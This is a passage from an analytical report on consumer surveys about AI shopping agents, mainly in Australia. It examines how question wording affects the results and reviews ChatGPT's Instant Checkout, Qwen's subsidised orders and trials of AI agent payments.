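People could choose several items, so the share willing to give at least one card number is between 24% and 44%. Both estimates for the payment step, 24% and 31%, fall in that range, which is some reassurance that they are about right. The match needn't be exact, because an agent can pay without receiving a card number, for instance by using a digital wallet or a payment token. Some people who refused to share their card number might accept that if they knew about it.

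More surprisingly, 60% of respondents did not agree to share their home address, which an agent needs to complete an order for home delivery. Either many of them would want to type it into the shop's page themselves, or they hadn't thought through what the agent needs.

### The companies Australians would use

Visa asked people which companies' AI shopping services they would feel comfortable using. In Australia, 48% chose PayPal, 37% Amazon, 37% Mastercard, 36% Visa and 35% Apple. Fewer chose OpenAI (29%), Google (21%), their main bank (20%) or Meta (15%), and 13% chose none of the companies listed.

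The Commerce and PayPal results gave a trust figure for payment providers but none for technology companies. Visa asked about both in one question, and payment brands did better than most technology brands, though Apple nearly matched Visa and Mastercard. Google and Meta, which brought AI purchasing tools to Australia in 2026, were among the less popular choices. The figures are more believable because Visa, which sponsored the survey, finished well behind PayPal and level with Mastercard, its main rival.

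More of the Australians surveyed were comfortable with OpenAI than with their own bank. This weakens the sales argument in Visa's article for retailers, that financial institutions have "a clear advantage over standalone AI platforms". The advantage seems to belong to a few payment brands rather than to financial institutions in general.

### What Visa sells

Visa profits when people make more card payments. Higher payment volumes and more processed transactions drove the 13% revenue growth described in Morningstar's *Visa Reports Higher 4Q Profit on Payment Volumes, Transactions Growth* (2026). Visa stands to gain if AI agents make purchases easier or persuade people to pay by card instead of another way.

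Visa also sells technology that lets AI agents make payments. It introduced Visa Intelligent Commerce in April 2025 in *Find and Buy with AI*, promising that shoppers could set spending limits and conditions for an agent. Visa's developer documentation lists the product's parts as checks on the agent, purchase instructions approved by the consumer, and payment tokens. The Australians surveyed worried most about data security, and the survey report recommends tokens to address this. The report ends by inviting companies to work with Visa on Intelligent Commerce.

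In April 2026, Visa (2026) announced that ANZ, NAB, ING, the instalment-payment company Zip and other Australian firms had joined a programme for testing payments made by AI agents. By October, nearly 50 AI partners worldwide were using Visa's system in live operation, and Visa expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

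High replacement rates help to persuade banks and retailers to sign up, and Visa has tended to make its results sound simpler and more favourable than they are. Its article describes the three-country discovery rate of 73% as the share of shoppers "interested in using AI agents". The rate excludes people who do this stage only in person, and it may be mislabelled. Visa's report also describes 44% of Australians as "likely to use" an agent, but the question was whether an AI agent on a retailer's site would make people more likely to buy from shops they hadn't used in the past three months. The 44% are those who said it would, while 38% said it would make no difference and 18% said they would be less likely to buy there.

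Respondents were more enthusiastic about using the service in the video than the 44% suggests. If it were available, 57% expected to use it at least a few times a month, and 17% expected never to use it. Visa could have advertised the 57%, so the misdescription looks more like carelessness than a consistent effort to exaggerate.

### What the video may have done to the answers

Showing people a video before asking about an unfamiliar product helps because everyone then judges roughly the same thing, instead of each imagining a different kind of agent. Some people who would have refused "AI at checkout" in the abstract may have accepted it once they saw what it involved.

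But Visa sells agent payments, so it had little reason to show an agent buying the wrong size or booking a flight for the wrong day. If the agent in its video made no mistakes, respondents were judging a more reliable product than real agents are. Watching the purchases also takes much less effort than correcting a mistake or arranging a return. For these reasons, the video probably raised the replacement rates, though by how much is unknown. Measuring the effect would have required a second group that answered the same questions without seeing the video, and Visa's description of the survey mentions no such group.

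The video's effect could be large, judging by a rough comparison with another study Visa commissioned in the same year. In September 2025 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 14,764 adults in 14 Asia-Pacific markets. Visa's *74% of Asia Pacific Consumers Already Use AI to Shop* (2026) reports that only 16% of New Zealanders expressed interest in AI-enabled online shopping. In the survey with the video, 47% of New Zealanders expected to use the service at least a few times a month. The YouGov sample had no upper age limit and the question was different, so the gap can't be due to the video alone.

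Familiar brands in the video could also have made the answers more positive. In a US poll published in September 2026, Visa (2026) found that 23% of people trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, while 61% would trust Visa to handle payments made through agents. In its account of the 2025 survey, Visa doesn't say whether the video included its own name or any other payment brand.

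## Other surveys and why their figures differ

In similar surveys, the share of people who would accept AI making a purchase ranges from 4% to 51%, and much of that spread comes from the wording of the questions. The research firm Conjointly and the payments company Adyen both ran surveys in Australia in 2026. In the United States, Clutch also reported a figure of 4%, along with a much higher one from the same respondents.

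### Ten tasks without checking first

Conjointly questioned 1,442 Australian adults in October 2026 in its regular Brand Tracker survey. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 26% would consider using a personal AI agent, 51% would not and 23% were unsure. Conjointly also listed ten everyday tasks and asked which ones people would let an agent do without checking with them first. Laguilles gives figures for six of the ten tasks and for the people who chose none.

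| Task | Would let an agent do it unchecked |
|---|---|
| Add items to a shopping list | 25% |
| Negotiate a lower bill | 19% |
| Manage a calendar | 17% |
| Make a restaurant reservation | 17% |
| Book flights or holidays | 8% |
| Make a purchase | 7% |
| None of the ten | 50% |

The shopping list ranked first, so the other four tasks scored at most 25%. The two of the six tasks that involve spending the user's money ranked last. More than twice as many people would let AI negotiate a bill, which is meant to save money, as would let it make a purchase. The 7% figure has a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

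Half of the sample would let an agent do at least one task unchecked, but only 26% would consider using an agent at all. Most of the difference probably comes from the 23% who were unsure. They may not want an agent but can still name a task they would give it if they had one.

Conjointly is a market research firm, so it has less at stake in the answers than a company that sells payment services. Its question is also unusually clear about how much control the agent has. The words "without checking first" rule out a purchase confirmation, so the 7% measures support for an agent that buys without asking. It doesn't measure how many people would accept an agent that asks before it pays.

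### Comfortable, or fully comfortable

Adyen processes payments for large retailers. It commissioned YouGov to question 2,012 Australian adults online in March and April 2026, the same two months in which Logica ran the survey for Commerce and PayPal. Adyen (2026) reports that 64% had used AI assistants to help browse, compare or discover products. It also reports that 64% were uncomfortable with AI completing a purchase for them, while 26% were comfortable. (The two 64% figures match by coincidence, and the press release calls the 26% "one in five", although it is more than a quarter.)

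Adyen also reports that 5% were "fully comfortable letting AI buy independently". Adyen may have asked a separate question about AI buying on its own, in which case the 5% is close to Conjointly's 7%. Or the 5% may have chosen the top of a scale when asked about AI completing a purchase. In that case, the other 21% were fairly comfortable with the same thing, and whoever wrote the release added the word "independently".

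Adyen's *Over Half of US Shoppers Would Trust AI To Shop* (2026) reports that 51% of American shoppers were open to AI handling the whole shopping process, including the final purchase. This is almost twice the 26% in Australia.

National attitudes probably explain only part of the gap. Conjointly also asked 1,385 Americans its questions, and 32% of them would consider a personal agent, compared with 26% of Australians. Forty percent of the Americans would not trust an agent with any of the ten tasks, compared with 50% of Australians. The two countries differ by 6 and 10 points on these questions, but by 25 points in Adyen's figures. Wording probably explains most of the rest, because being "open to" something is a weaker commitment than being comfortable with it. Adyen then changed "open to" to "would trust" in its American headline.

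### How 20%, 48% and 64% of Australians can all use AI to shop

Estimates of how many Australians already shop with AI vary widely. Commerce and PayPal's figure is one in five, and Adyen's is 64%. A 2025 YouGov survey for PayPal reportedly found that 48% used AI for product search and 18% fully trusted its recommendations.

Timing can't explain the gap between 20% and 64%, since the two surveys took place in the same months. The choice of respondents should have narrowed the gap, because only Commerce and PayPal limited their sample to recent online shoppers.

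The remaining explanation is that the surveys asked different questions. Adyen counted people who "have used" AI, which includes anyone who once asked ChatGPT about a product. Commerce and PayPal counted people who were, in AdNews' words, "already using AI tools when shopping online", which sounds more like a habit. Adyen also named three light activities (browsing, comparing and discovering), which may have reminded people of times they wouldn't otherwise have counted as shopping with AI.

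Clutch's American survey allows a rough test of the first explanation, because it measured occasional and regular use among the same people. Godreau (2026), in *Agentic Commerce*, reports that 65% had used an AI assistant to research products, but only 32%, about half as many, did so weekly. Among those who shopped for the 2025 holidays, 34% used an assistant to help. Halving Adyen's 64% gives 32%, which closes nearly three-quarters of the gap between 64% and 20%.

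When surveys are further apart, growth in use can affect their figures. A mid-2025 survey of more than 1,000 Australians by the software company Adobe found that 30% had used AI assistants to shop online, according to Mediaweek's *Adobe report shows agentic AI adoption surges*. Adobe also asked about past use, yet its figure is less than half of Adyen's. Use may have roughly doubled in the nine months or so between the surveys, which is possible given that Adyen found the share of American shoppers using AI assistants rose from 12% to 35% in a year. But "to shop online" is also narrower than "to help browse", so we can't calculate a growth rate from the two figures.

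The press made the surveys look more contradictory than they are. In *Retailers go all in on AI, shoppers hit the brakes at checkout*, Gupta (2026) introduces Adyen's results by saying that 64% of Australians "use AI to shop", which clashes with Commerce and PayPal's 20%. With Adyen's original wording, both figures can be true: in early 2026, about two-thirds of Australians had tried AI for some part of shopping, and perhaps a fifth of online shoppers thought of it as something they do.

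### Clutch's 4% and 27% came from the same people

Clutch surveyed 403 American consumers through SurveyMonkey on 17 December 2025. When asked which shopping tasks they were most comfortable handing off to AI, 54% chose finding the best price, 42% comparing specifications and 41% summarising reviews. Only 4%, or about 16 people, chose completing a purchase.

Clutch's figure matches the Australian 4% partly by luck, since its margin of error is nearly 2 points. Clutch's four percentages add up to 141%, so respondents could choose several tasks, and still only 4% chose checkout. A question that allows several answers can therefore produce a figure that low, which weakens the case that Commerce and PayPal's respondents could pick only one stage.

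Godreau also overstates the result, writing that "only 4% would let AI complete a purchase". The survey asked shoppers which tasks they were most comfortable handing to AI, so the 96% who didn't name this one had not refused to let AI do it.

In a separate question, 27% said they would feel comfortable completing a purchase in an AI platform if the checkout process felt secure. Another 29% needed more information, and 44% would not be comfortable. The 27% and the 4% both appear to be shares of the whole sample, because Clutch counted only people who finished the survey and presents neither figure as a share of a smaller group. So at least 23% of respondents would be comfortable buying in an AI platform with a secure checkout but did not choose completing a purchase as a task to hand to AI.

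The two results are compatible because the questions describe different things. Handing off a purchase means letting the AI make it, while someone who completes a purchase "in an AI platform" may do everything personally, as with the Buy button in Google's chatbots. Respondents to the second question also had to assume that the checkout felt secure, which removed much of what worried them. In the sample, 63% worried about data privacy in AI-assisted purchasing and 52% about misuse of their personal information. The second question was also a direct one, so completing a purchase didn't have to compete with finding the best price.

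The 4% looks low even as a measure of support for AI that buys on its own. Clutch also asked which AI features people wanted, and 19% were interested in automatic reordering, in which software buys a product again without the shopper pressing anything. That is nearly five times the share who chose to hand off "completing a purchase".

Clutch's survey deserves less weight than the Australian ones. Its sample is small, so the 27% has a margin of error of more than 4 points. According to the account of its method, the questions were about "brand authenticity", a phrase apparently left over from another survey. Godreau's article also directs readers to the AI and web agencies that Clutch lists. These problems have little effect on the comparison between 4% and 27%, since any fault in the sample applies to both.

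### Choose one, tick all that apply, or answer yes or no

Survey researchers have measured how much a question's format alone can change people's answers. In the three common formats for a list, people choose one item, tick all that apply, or answer yes or no to each.

Figures fall most when respondents can choose only one item. In YouGov's *Harris-Trump Issue Handling*, a poll from the 2024 American election campaign, 78% rated the economy "very important", but only 21% picked it as their most important issue. The poll was not an experiment, and "most important" is a stricter test than "very important", but it shows that an item most people consider very important can score low when each person can choose only one. If Commerce and PayPal used a single-choice question, their 4% could be low for the same reason.

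People sometimes tick several boxes when a survey question asks for one answer. Cape, of the research firm SSI, describes two tests in which people were asked their "main motivation" for exercising. In the first, only 57% ticked a single box. In the second, which added an instruction to select only one reason, 63% did. Unless the software accepts only one answer, the results mix first choices with longer lists, and the percentages have no clear meaning.

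Asking people to answer yes or no to each option, instead of ticking all that apply, makes a smaller difference to the results, but researchers have studied it far more. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, randomly gave students at Washington State University one format or the other. Over 16 comparisons, students ticked an average of 4.1 options in one format and said yes to 5.0 in the other. The lists had 9 to 15 options, so the difference is about 7 percentage points per option. It was largest for an opinion question about which descriptions fitted the campus, where students ticked an average of 4.4 of 12 descriptions but said yes to 6.6, a difference of 18 points per option.

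The likely reason is effort. A person ticking boxes can stop after finding a few that seem good enough, while a yes-or-no list requires a decision on every line. Students took two and a half times as long over the yes-or-no lists. In eight of ten tests, those who ticked quickly chose an option more often when it was near the top of the list than when it was near the bottom. This could lower the figure for checkout in a questionnaire that lists the stages of shopping in their natural order, since payment comes near the end.

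Smyth and colleagues also point out that people may leave a box blank because the option doesn't apply to them, they are undecided, or they overlooked it. The 96% who didn't tick AI help at checkout in Commerce and PayPal's survey could include all three groups.

Smyth and colleagues tested whether the extra yeses came from politeness, since some people prefer agreeing to disagreeing, by adding a "don't know" or "neutral" answer to two questions. This took no answers away from "yes". YouGov tested accuracy more directly in 2023 by asking Americans whether they had ever tried water. In the yes-or-no version 99% said they had, but only 93% ticked it in a list of drinks. Among adults under 30, 16% left water unticked. The two formats differed more on other questions in the same research. Wine went from 74% when people ticked to 84% when they answered yes or no, and owning a smartphone went from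 75% to 90%.

Question format seems to affect answers about attitudes more than answers about facts. In *Endorsement of Select All versus Forced Choice Response Options* (2025), Kaplan, Yu and Williams of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics randomly assigned 1,008 people either to select every option that applied or to answer yes or no to each one. The yes-or-no format raised agreement by 15.0 points for attitudes, 10.6 for ways of looking for work, 7.7 for appliances in the home and 3.2 for apps. They didn't test hypothetical questions, such as whether someone would want AI help at checkout, but these are closer to questions about attitudes than to questions about appliances.

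Yes-or-no grids probably produce higher figures than tick lists in Australia too. Thomas and Klein's *Merely incidental* reports five web experiments in which the grids did so whatever the topic, language or country. *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats*, however, reports differences of only 0.05 and 3.1 points in two surveys by MeasuringU, a firm that studies how people use products, and argues that it is too early to abandon tick lists. It also cites a difference of 0.8% from Smyth and colleagues as evidence that the effect is small. This seems to be a mistake, because their results amount to about 7 points per option.

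If Commerce and PayPal let people tick several stages, switching to yes-or-no questions might have raised the 4%. Adding the full 15 points that Kaplan and colleagues found for attitudes would give 19%, while a proportional increase, like the one from 4.1 options to 5.0, would give only about 5%. The lower figure has some support because unpopular answers have tended to change less. YouGov, for example, found that 5% of Americans were vegetarian with one format and 6% with the other. Neither increase would bring the 4% anywhere near 63%. The change of format wouldn't fully explain the gap between Clutch's 4% and 27% either, so the assumption of security and the question of who makes the purchase must also have had some effect.

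### Who answers, and what they are picturing

Age makes a large difference. In Conjointly's survey, 38% of people under 30 would consider a personal AI agent, as would 34% of those aged 30 to 55, but only 12% of those over 55. Nearly two-thirds of the oldest group would not trust an agent with any of the ten tasks. If Conjointly had left out everyone over 55, its overall figure would have been between 34% and 38% instead of 26%.

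Commerce (2026) found that 63% of its Australian respondents were interested in an agentic shopping tool, while interest in Conjointly's survey reached only 38% even among under-30s, so age can't explain the difference. The description of the product probably matters more. Conjointly asked about a "personal AI agent" that manages a calendar and negotiates bills, which needs access to much more of a person's life than a shopping tool does. Conjointly also let people say they were unsure, and nearly a quarter did. A survey without that option pushes unsure people towards yes or no.

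Restricting a question to people who already use AI raises the figures again. IAB's *When AI Guides the Shopping Journey* (2025), from a trade body for online advertising, reports that 46% of people who shop with AI fully trusted its recommendations and that 89% double-checked the information elsewhere. In Clutch's survey, which included people who had never used AI for shopping, 17% generally trusted products that AI recommended. Even if all of that 17% came from the 65% who had used AI to research products, they would make up only 26% of those users, so the choice of respondents explains at most about a third of the gap between 17% and 46%. PYMNTS's *Everyday Planning and Shopping Lead Consumer Shift to AI Assistants* reports that even among Americans who avoid conversational AI, more than one in five were interested in an autonomous agent for everyday planning, organisation, shopping or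 purchasing.

Mentioning approval in a survey question appears to strongly affect the answers, although nobody has isolated the effect. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) covers a report in which 74% of consumers trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend, yet only one in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval. Those questions are very different, so the Adyen and Conjointly surveys are a better comparison, as both asked Australian adults in 2026 about AI making a purchase. Adyen's question, as reported, doesn't mention approval, and 26% were comfortable. Conjointly's question ruled approval out, and 7% agreed. The surveys also differed in format and month, so approval may not account for all 19 points of the gap. To measure its effect, a pollster would have to ask half of a sample about an agent that buys only after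 a final "yes" and the other half about one that buys without asking.

### The surveys side by side

| Survey and sponsor | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce and PayPal | March–April 2026 | 1,000 Australians who had bought online in the past month | Interested in trying an agentic shopping tool | 63% |
| | | | Want AI help at checkout | 4% |
| Visa | 2025 | 1,600 Australians aged 18 to 65 who shop online monthly, after a video | Would let an agent enter payment details | 24% or 31%, depending on which chart labels are right |
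| PayPal, by YouGov | 2025 | Australians | Use AI for product search | 48% |
| | | | Fully trust its recommendations | 18% |
| Adobe, in Mediaweek | Mid-2025 | Over 1,000 Australians | Have used AI assistants to shop online | 30% |
| Adyen, by YouGov | March–April 2026 | 2,012 Australian adults | Have used AI to browse, compare or discover products | 64% |
| | | | Comfortable with AI completing a purchase | 26% |
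| | | | Fully comfortable letting AI buy independently | 5% |
| Conjointly, in Laguilles | October 2026 | 1,442 Australian adults | Would consider a personal AI agent | 26% |
| | | | Would let it make a purchase without checking first | 7% |
| Clutch, in Godreau | December 2025 | 403 US consumers | Most comfortable handing off a completed purchase | 4% |
| | | | Comfortable buying in an AI platform if checkout felt secure | 27% |
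| Adyen | Published January 2026 | US shoppers | Open to AI handling everything, including the final purchase | 51% |
| IAB | Published October 2025 | People who shop with AI | Fully trust its recommendations | 46% |

Under almost every question wording, people accept AI more readily for the steps before a purchase than for the purchase itself. The best evidence comes from surveys that asked about both in the same question. In Clutch's list, 54% chose finding the best price and 4% chose completing a purchase. In Conjointly's, 25% would let an agent add to a shopping list and 7% would let it buy. Adyen's figures also fit this pattern, though they compare what people have done with what they would be comfortable with. Visa's summary charts fit it too, but if those are the charts with the swapped labels, Visa's data contradict the pattern.

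A different question format would probably not reverse the order. In YouGov's experiment with drinks, switching formats moved some figures by 10 points or more, but the drinks' popularity ranking stayed much the same.

The size of the gap varies far more between surveys, because support for AI at the point of purchase depends on how much control the shopper gives up. Support was 7% when Conjointly ruled out any check by the user. It was around a quarter when Adyen did not specify whether the user could check the purchase, and when Clutch described a purchase that people could complete themselves.

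## What happened when ChatGPT offered checkout

From September 2025 to March 2026, Americans could buy products inside ChatGPT through a feature called Instant Checkout, but few seem to have done so. Walmart found that shoppers completed purchases in the chatbot at a third of the rate they did after clicking through to its own website. This fits the survey finding that people want AI's help with research more than with payment. But Instant Checkout also had few shops, let shoppers buy only one item at a time and didn't support loyalty programs, so shoppers' reluctance is only one possible reason it failed.

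### How a purchase in ChatGPT worked

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025 for users in the United States, including those on the free plan. The first sellers were American shops on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. In *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI promised to add more than a million Shopify merchants soon, and to allow purchases of several items at once and expand to more countries later.

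A purchase began with a request such as "best running shoes under $100". ChatGPT showed products from across the web, and the shopper could tap "Buy" on any whose seller had joined. According to Search Engine Land's *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT brings agentic commerce to life*, the shopper then confirmed the payment and shipping details, and ChatGPT passed them to the shop. The shop sent back its delivery options, and the shopper chose one. ChatGPT subscribers could use the card OpenAI had on file. Everyone else had to enter a card or use an express payment service.

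The shop then accepted or declined the order, took payment through its usual provider and sent the goods. It remained the seller and dealt with returns. Shops paid OpenAI a small fee on each sale, while shoppers paid nothing extra. OpenAI said that joining didn't improve a product's place in the results, although it was a factor when ChatGPT ranked shops selling the same product.

Instant Checkout required the shopper to approve every payment, so it was much closer to the Buy button that Google later brought to Australia than to an agent that buys on its own.

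### Few shops and few sales

Most of the million promised shops never joined. Shopify's president told an investor conference on 3 March 2026 that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. About a month earlier, Shopify had given the research firm Forrester a figure closer to 30, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*.

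Etsy had millions of items available, but a spokesperson said in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) that the company didn't see a large volume of sales. The spokesperson didn't find this surprising for such a new way to shop, and said ChatGPT was sending useful traffic to Etsy's own site.

Walmart (2025) announced in October that it would join Instant Checkout, saying that customers could "simply chat and buy". PayPal, which later sponsored the survey that produced the 4% figure, had also agreed to supply its wallet for Instant Checkout from 2026, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI, PayPal partner to launch first payments wallet on ChatGPT*.

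According to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March 2026. Logica began surveying shoppers for PayPal and Commerce that month. Three weeks after the removal, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) explained that the first version had lacked "flexibility", so shops would use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. The feature may have remained available to a few sellers, because TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* noted that OpenAI's documentation still described it as available to approved partners.

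Some retailers still chose to sell through AI assistants. On the day OpenAI gave its explanation, the clothing chain Gap said it would sell directly inside Google's Gemini, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

### What Walmart's one-third measures

Walmart began offering about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout in November 2025. Daniel Danker, who runs AI and product design at Walmart, said shoppers were one-third as likely to complete a purchase inside the chat as when they clicked through to Walmart's site. Search Engine Land reports that he called the experience "unsatisfying".

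A conversion rate is the share of shopping visits that end in a purchase. Danker gave only the ratio, but the rates could be, for example, 6% for people who clicked through to Walmart's site and 2% for people buying in the chat. Both groups had started in ChatGPT, so the gap can't come from a difference between people who use AI for shopping and people who don't. Walmart's ratio is therefore more informative about checkout than Etsy's low sales, which could mean that few Etsy customers were using ChatGPT.

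The comparison Modern Retail describes wasn't an experiment, though, and the products sold inside the chatbot may have been quite different from those that required a click to Walmart's site. People who click through may also be closer to buying. Expedia, the travel company, says visitors who reach it from AI search also convert at high rates.

Walmart had reason to prefer its own checkout, where it can suggest other products. Danker gave the figure as Walmart was replacing Instant Checkout with its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. Still, Walmart had promoted Instant Checkout only five months earlier, and a threefold gap is hard to dismiss. The chat checkout probably did worse, but it is much less certain that it did three times worse for the same shopper and the same product.

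### How many people research with AI and how many buy

In December 2025, Forrester asked American adults who use the internet whether they had searched for products with ChatGPT in the past month. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, 35% said they had, compared with 32% of millennials, 23% of Generation X and less than 10% of older people.

There is less evidence about buying. In March 2026 Forrester surveyed regular users of AI chatbots and search tools in the United States, Britain and Canada. Asking general questions and researching products were the two most common uses, and completing a purchase was the least common. Forrester published the ranking without percentages. Availability partly explains this result. OpenAI had launched Instant Checkout only in the United States, so British and Canadian respondents had little chance to use it regularly.

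The grocery delivery company Instacart told Modern Retail that only a very small percentage of its orders come directly through AI agents, even though its ChatGPT app sends shoppers to Instacart's own website to pay as usual. So some of the weak sales at Etsy and elsewhere may have had nothing to do with checkout.

### Reluctant shoppers or a poor checkout

The shortage of shops helps explain why total sales were low. Shoppers who rarely see a Buy button won't learn to look for one. But the shortage can't easily explain Walmart's low conversion rate inside the chat, because that rate covers only products people could buy there. It also doesn't fit Etsy, which has millions of items.

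Danker blamed the one-item limit. He said customers feared getting "five boxes when they actually just want it all in one", and many already had other things in their Walmart basket. This is plausible for a shop like Walmart, whose announcement had suggested using ChatGPT to plan meals and restock household essentials, which usually means buying several items at once. It is less convincing for Etsy, where a person might well want a single vase.

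Buying in the chat could also mean giving up features of a shop's own website. In October 2025 an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout needed coupons, promotions, live stock levels, store pick-up and a link to the shop's loyalty program before it would be "ready for prime time". Modern Retail concluded that it "never got there". Walmart's replacement, Sparky in ChatGPT, lets shoppers link their Walmart account, use its loyalty program and pay through Walmart, so Walmart evidently thought such features mattered. If Sparky's conversion rate in ChatGPT came close to that of Walmart's website, the missing features would look like the main problem with Instant Checkout.

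Buying through ChatGPT took few steps, but problems around those steps seem to have made it clumsy. Forrester says that chatbots displayed products that were out of stock or that retailers had never meant to sell there. Someone on ChatGPT's free plan might also have had to type in a card number that Walmart's website already had saved, which would have made ChatGPT's checkout slower than Walmart's.

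The evidence that shoppers were reluctant to buy through ChatGPT comes largely from a report by the technology news site The Information, which several of these outlets cite. According to a person familiar with the project, OpenAI's staff realised that people were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there. This account doesn't explain why. Expedia says travellers want to book with a brand they trust, but it has a commercial interest in being that brand.

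In the surveys, the most common worry in Britain was that an agent would buy without approval, which Instant Checkout never did. Danker spoke of customers who feared what would happen "when checkout happens automatically after every single item", which suggests that some of them wrongly expected the feature to act alone. If so, it is hard to separate distrust from poor design, because a clearer checkout might have removed the fear.

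Some of the reluctance came from retailers. Marshal Cohen, who advises retailers at the research firm Circana, asked why a retailer would "give someone else control of my customer base". A retailer that sells through a chatbot loses the chance to show the customer other products. Retailers therefore had a reason to stay out of ChatGPT's checkout, or to leave it early, whatever their customers wanted.

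The one-item limit and the missing account features probably account for a good part of Walmart's gap. Walmart named or fixed these problems, and they would have put off even a shopper who trusted ChatGPT completely. Distrust may also have contributed, but nobody has measured how much. Doing so would take a trial in which a retailer randomly sent similar shoppers either to its website or to a chat checkout with the same basket, prices and loyalty points.

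### 120 million orders through Qwen

In China, Alibaba's Qwen chatbot app took more than 120 million orders from 6 to 11 February 2026, according to Wang's *Qwen App’s CNY campaign attracts over 120 million orders*, an article from the online-shopping company itself. Nearly half came from users in rural areas and counties outside the big cities. About 1.56 million people aged 60 or over made their first ever online purchase through the app, whereas older Australians were wary in Conjointly's survey.

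Alibaba was paying people to buy through its AI app. The campaign opened with a 25 yuan (about US$3.60) voucher for a free drink, according to Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). People got the free drinks and other coupons only if they completed a purchase in the app. KrASIA's *Alibaba's latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce* reports that ten million orders for milk tea and other drinks on the first day briefly overwhelmed the app and led Alibaba to pause parts of the promotion.

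Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan for the campaign, which works out to 25 yuan for each of the 120 million orders, the value of one voucher. The budget had to last beyond those six days, so not every order was free, but the subsidy was large enough to explain a great many of them.

Orders seem to have slowed after the first six days. Benzinga's *Alibaba's AI Just Handled 200 Million Orders* reports nearly 200 million orders over the two-week campaign. If the campaign began on 6 February, the app took about 20 million orders a day for the first six days and about 10 million a day for the next eight. Vouchers running out would cause such a drop, and the Lunar New Year holiday in the second week might too. Sales in an ordinary month without vouchers would be much better evidence of whether people like shopping this way. A commentary in the Oman Observer, *China’s AI freebies are a show of fear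 and greed* (2026), argues that one-off subsidies are a poor way to build loyalty.

Besides spending money, Alibaba had services of its own to build into Qwen, which set it apart from ChatGPT. It already ran the marketplace (Taobao), the grocery shops, the travel and ticket services and a payment connection through Alipay. It didn't have to persuade thousands of separate retailers to connect their systems, and many customers probably already had accounts. The most popular product, milk tea, also suited a chatbot because it is cheap, people know what they are getting, and they don't mind if it arrives by itself.

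Qwen's orders strongly suggest that most people don't refuse on principle to check out through a chatbot. It is still unclear whether they would choose to without a free drink.

### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI's first plan after March was to move checkout into apps that retailers build and run inside ChatGPT. These also started slowly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) found more than 300 apps, but they were hard to find in ChatGPT and had limited functions because the partner companies were holding back. Many of the retail apps, including those of Instacart and the hardware chain Lowe's, send shoppers to the retailer's website to pay.

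In June, Visa announced that it was putting its payment network into ChatGPT (ABC News, *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November, when it launched ChatGPT Wallet with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. Users add a card once. When one of OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, has prepared a purchase, the user reviews the items and total, then approves them with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent never receives the real card number. OpenAI is taking no cut of the sales for now (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026).

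Wallet avoids one of Instant Checkout's main weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), businesses can accept it with their existing payment systems, so an agent isn't limited to a short list of shops that have signed up. As with Muse, though, shops may block the agent by accident or on purpose, and their fraud checks may cancel the order. The week Wallet launched, United Airlines said it would stop agents from booking tickets.

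OpenAI eventually wants users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits they set beforehand, as quoted in Steele (2026), *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. For now, ChatGPT Wallet requires more approval from users than Instant Checkout did. It is also open to a much smaller group, Pro subscribers in the United States who have an American card.

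### What carries over to Australia

There is little reason to think Australians would have adopted Instant Checkout more readily than Americans. In the surveys, Australians were about as interested in AI shopping tools as Americans were, but fewer used them and fewer seemed comfortable letting AI complete a purchase.

Walmart's ratio is harder to apply elsewhere, because it depends on what people buy there and what they lose by leaving its website. Google's Buy button in Australia has the same one-item limit as Instant Checkout. A shopper buying paint, brushes and masking tape from Bunnings would face the problem of separate boxes that Danker described, but someone replacing a lipstick from Adore Beauty would not. The button does spare shoppers from entering their card and address, a nuisance of Instant Checkout, because Google Pay already holds both.

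The Chinese figures are the least applicable to Australia. Google has a chatbot and a wallet there, but it relies on other companies' shops, and Qwen's customers were responding to an offer of free drinks. Australian retailers could also try vouchers, which might work.

Better evidence would come from the Australian shops that have had Google's button since June 2026. Kogan or The Iconic could compare how often shoppers from Google's chatbot buy with the button and how often they buy after clicking through to the shop's site, ideally for the same products.

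## Mastercard's AI agent payments in Australia

Google's Buy button and ChatGPT's Instant Checkout gave people new places to shop, while Mastercard has concentrated on the payment itself. It wants approved AI agents to be able to pay at ordinary online shops, within limits the cardholder sets, and the cardholder's bank to know that an agent is paying. Mastercard (2026) announced the first two such payments on its Australian network in January 2026. Both were trials, and neither of the banks involved appears to have opened the service to ordinary customers since.

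### Cinema tickets and a room in Thredbo

In the first transaction, an AI agent used a Commonwealth Bank debit card to buy tickets from Event Cinemas. In the second, an agent used a Westpac credit card to book accommodation in Thredbo, a ski resort in New South Wales. Both agents ran on Matilda, a language model from the Melbourne company Maincode, and the payment company IPSI processed both purchases. Event Cinemas' owner, EVT, also runs the Thredbo resort, so both purchases may have been from the same company. They are a reasonable test of whether the payment messages work, but a poor test of how an agent handles unfamiliar shops.

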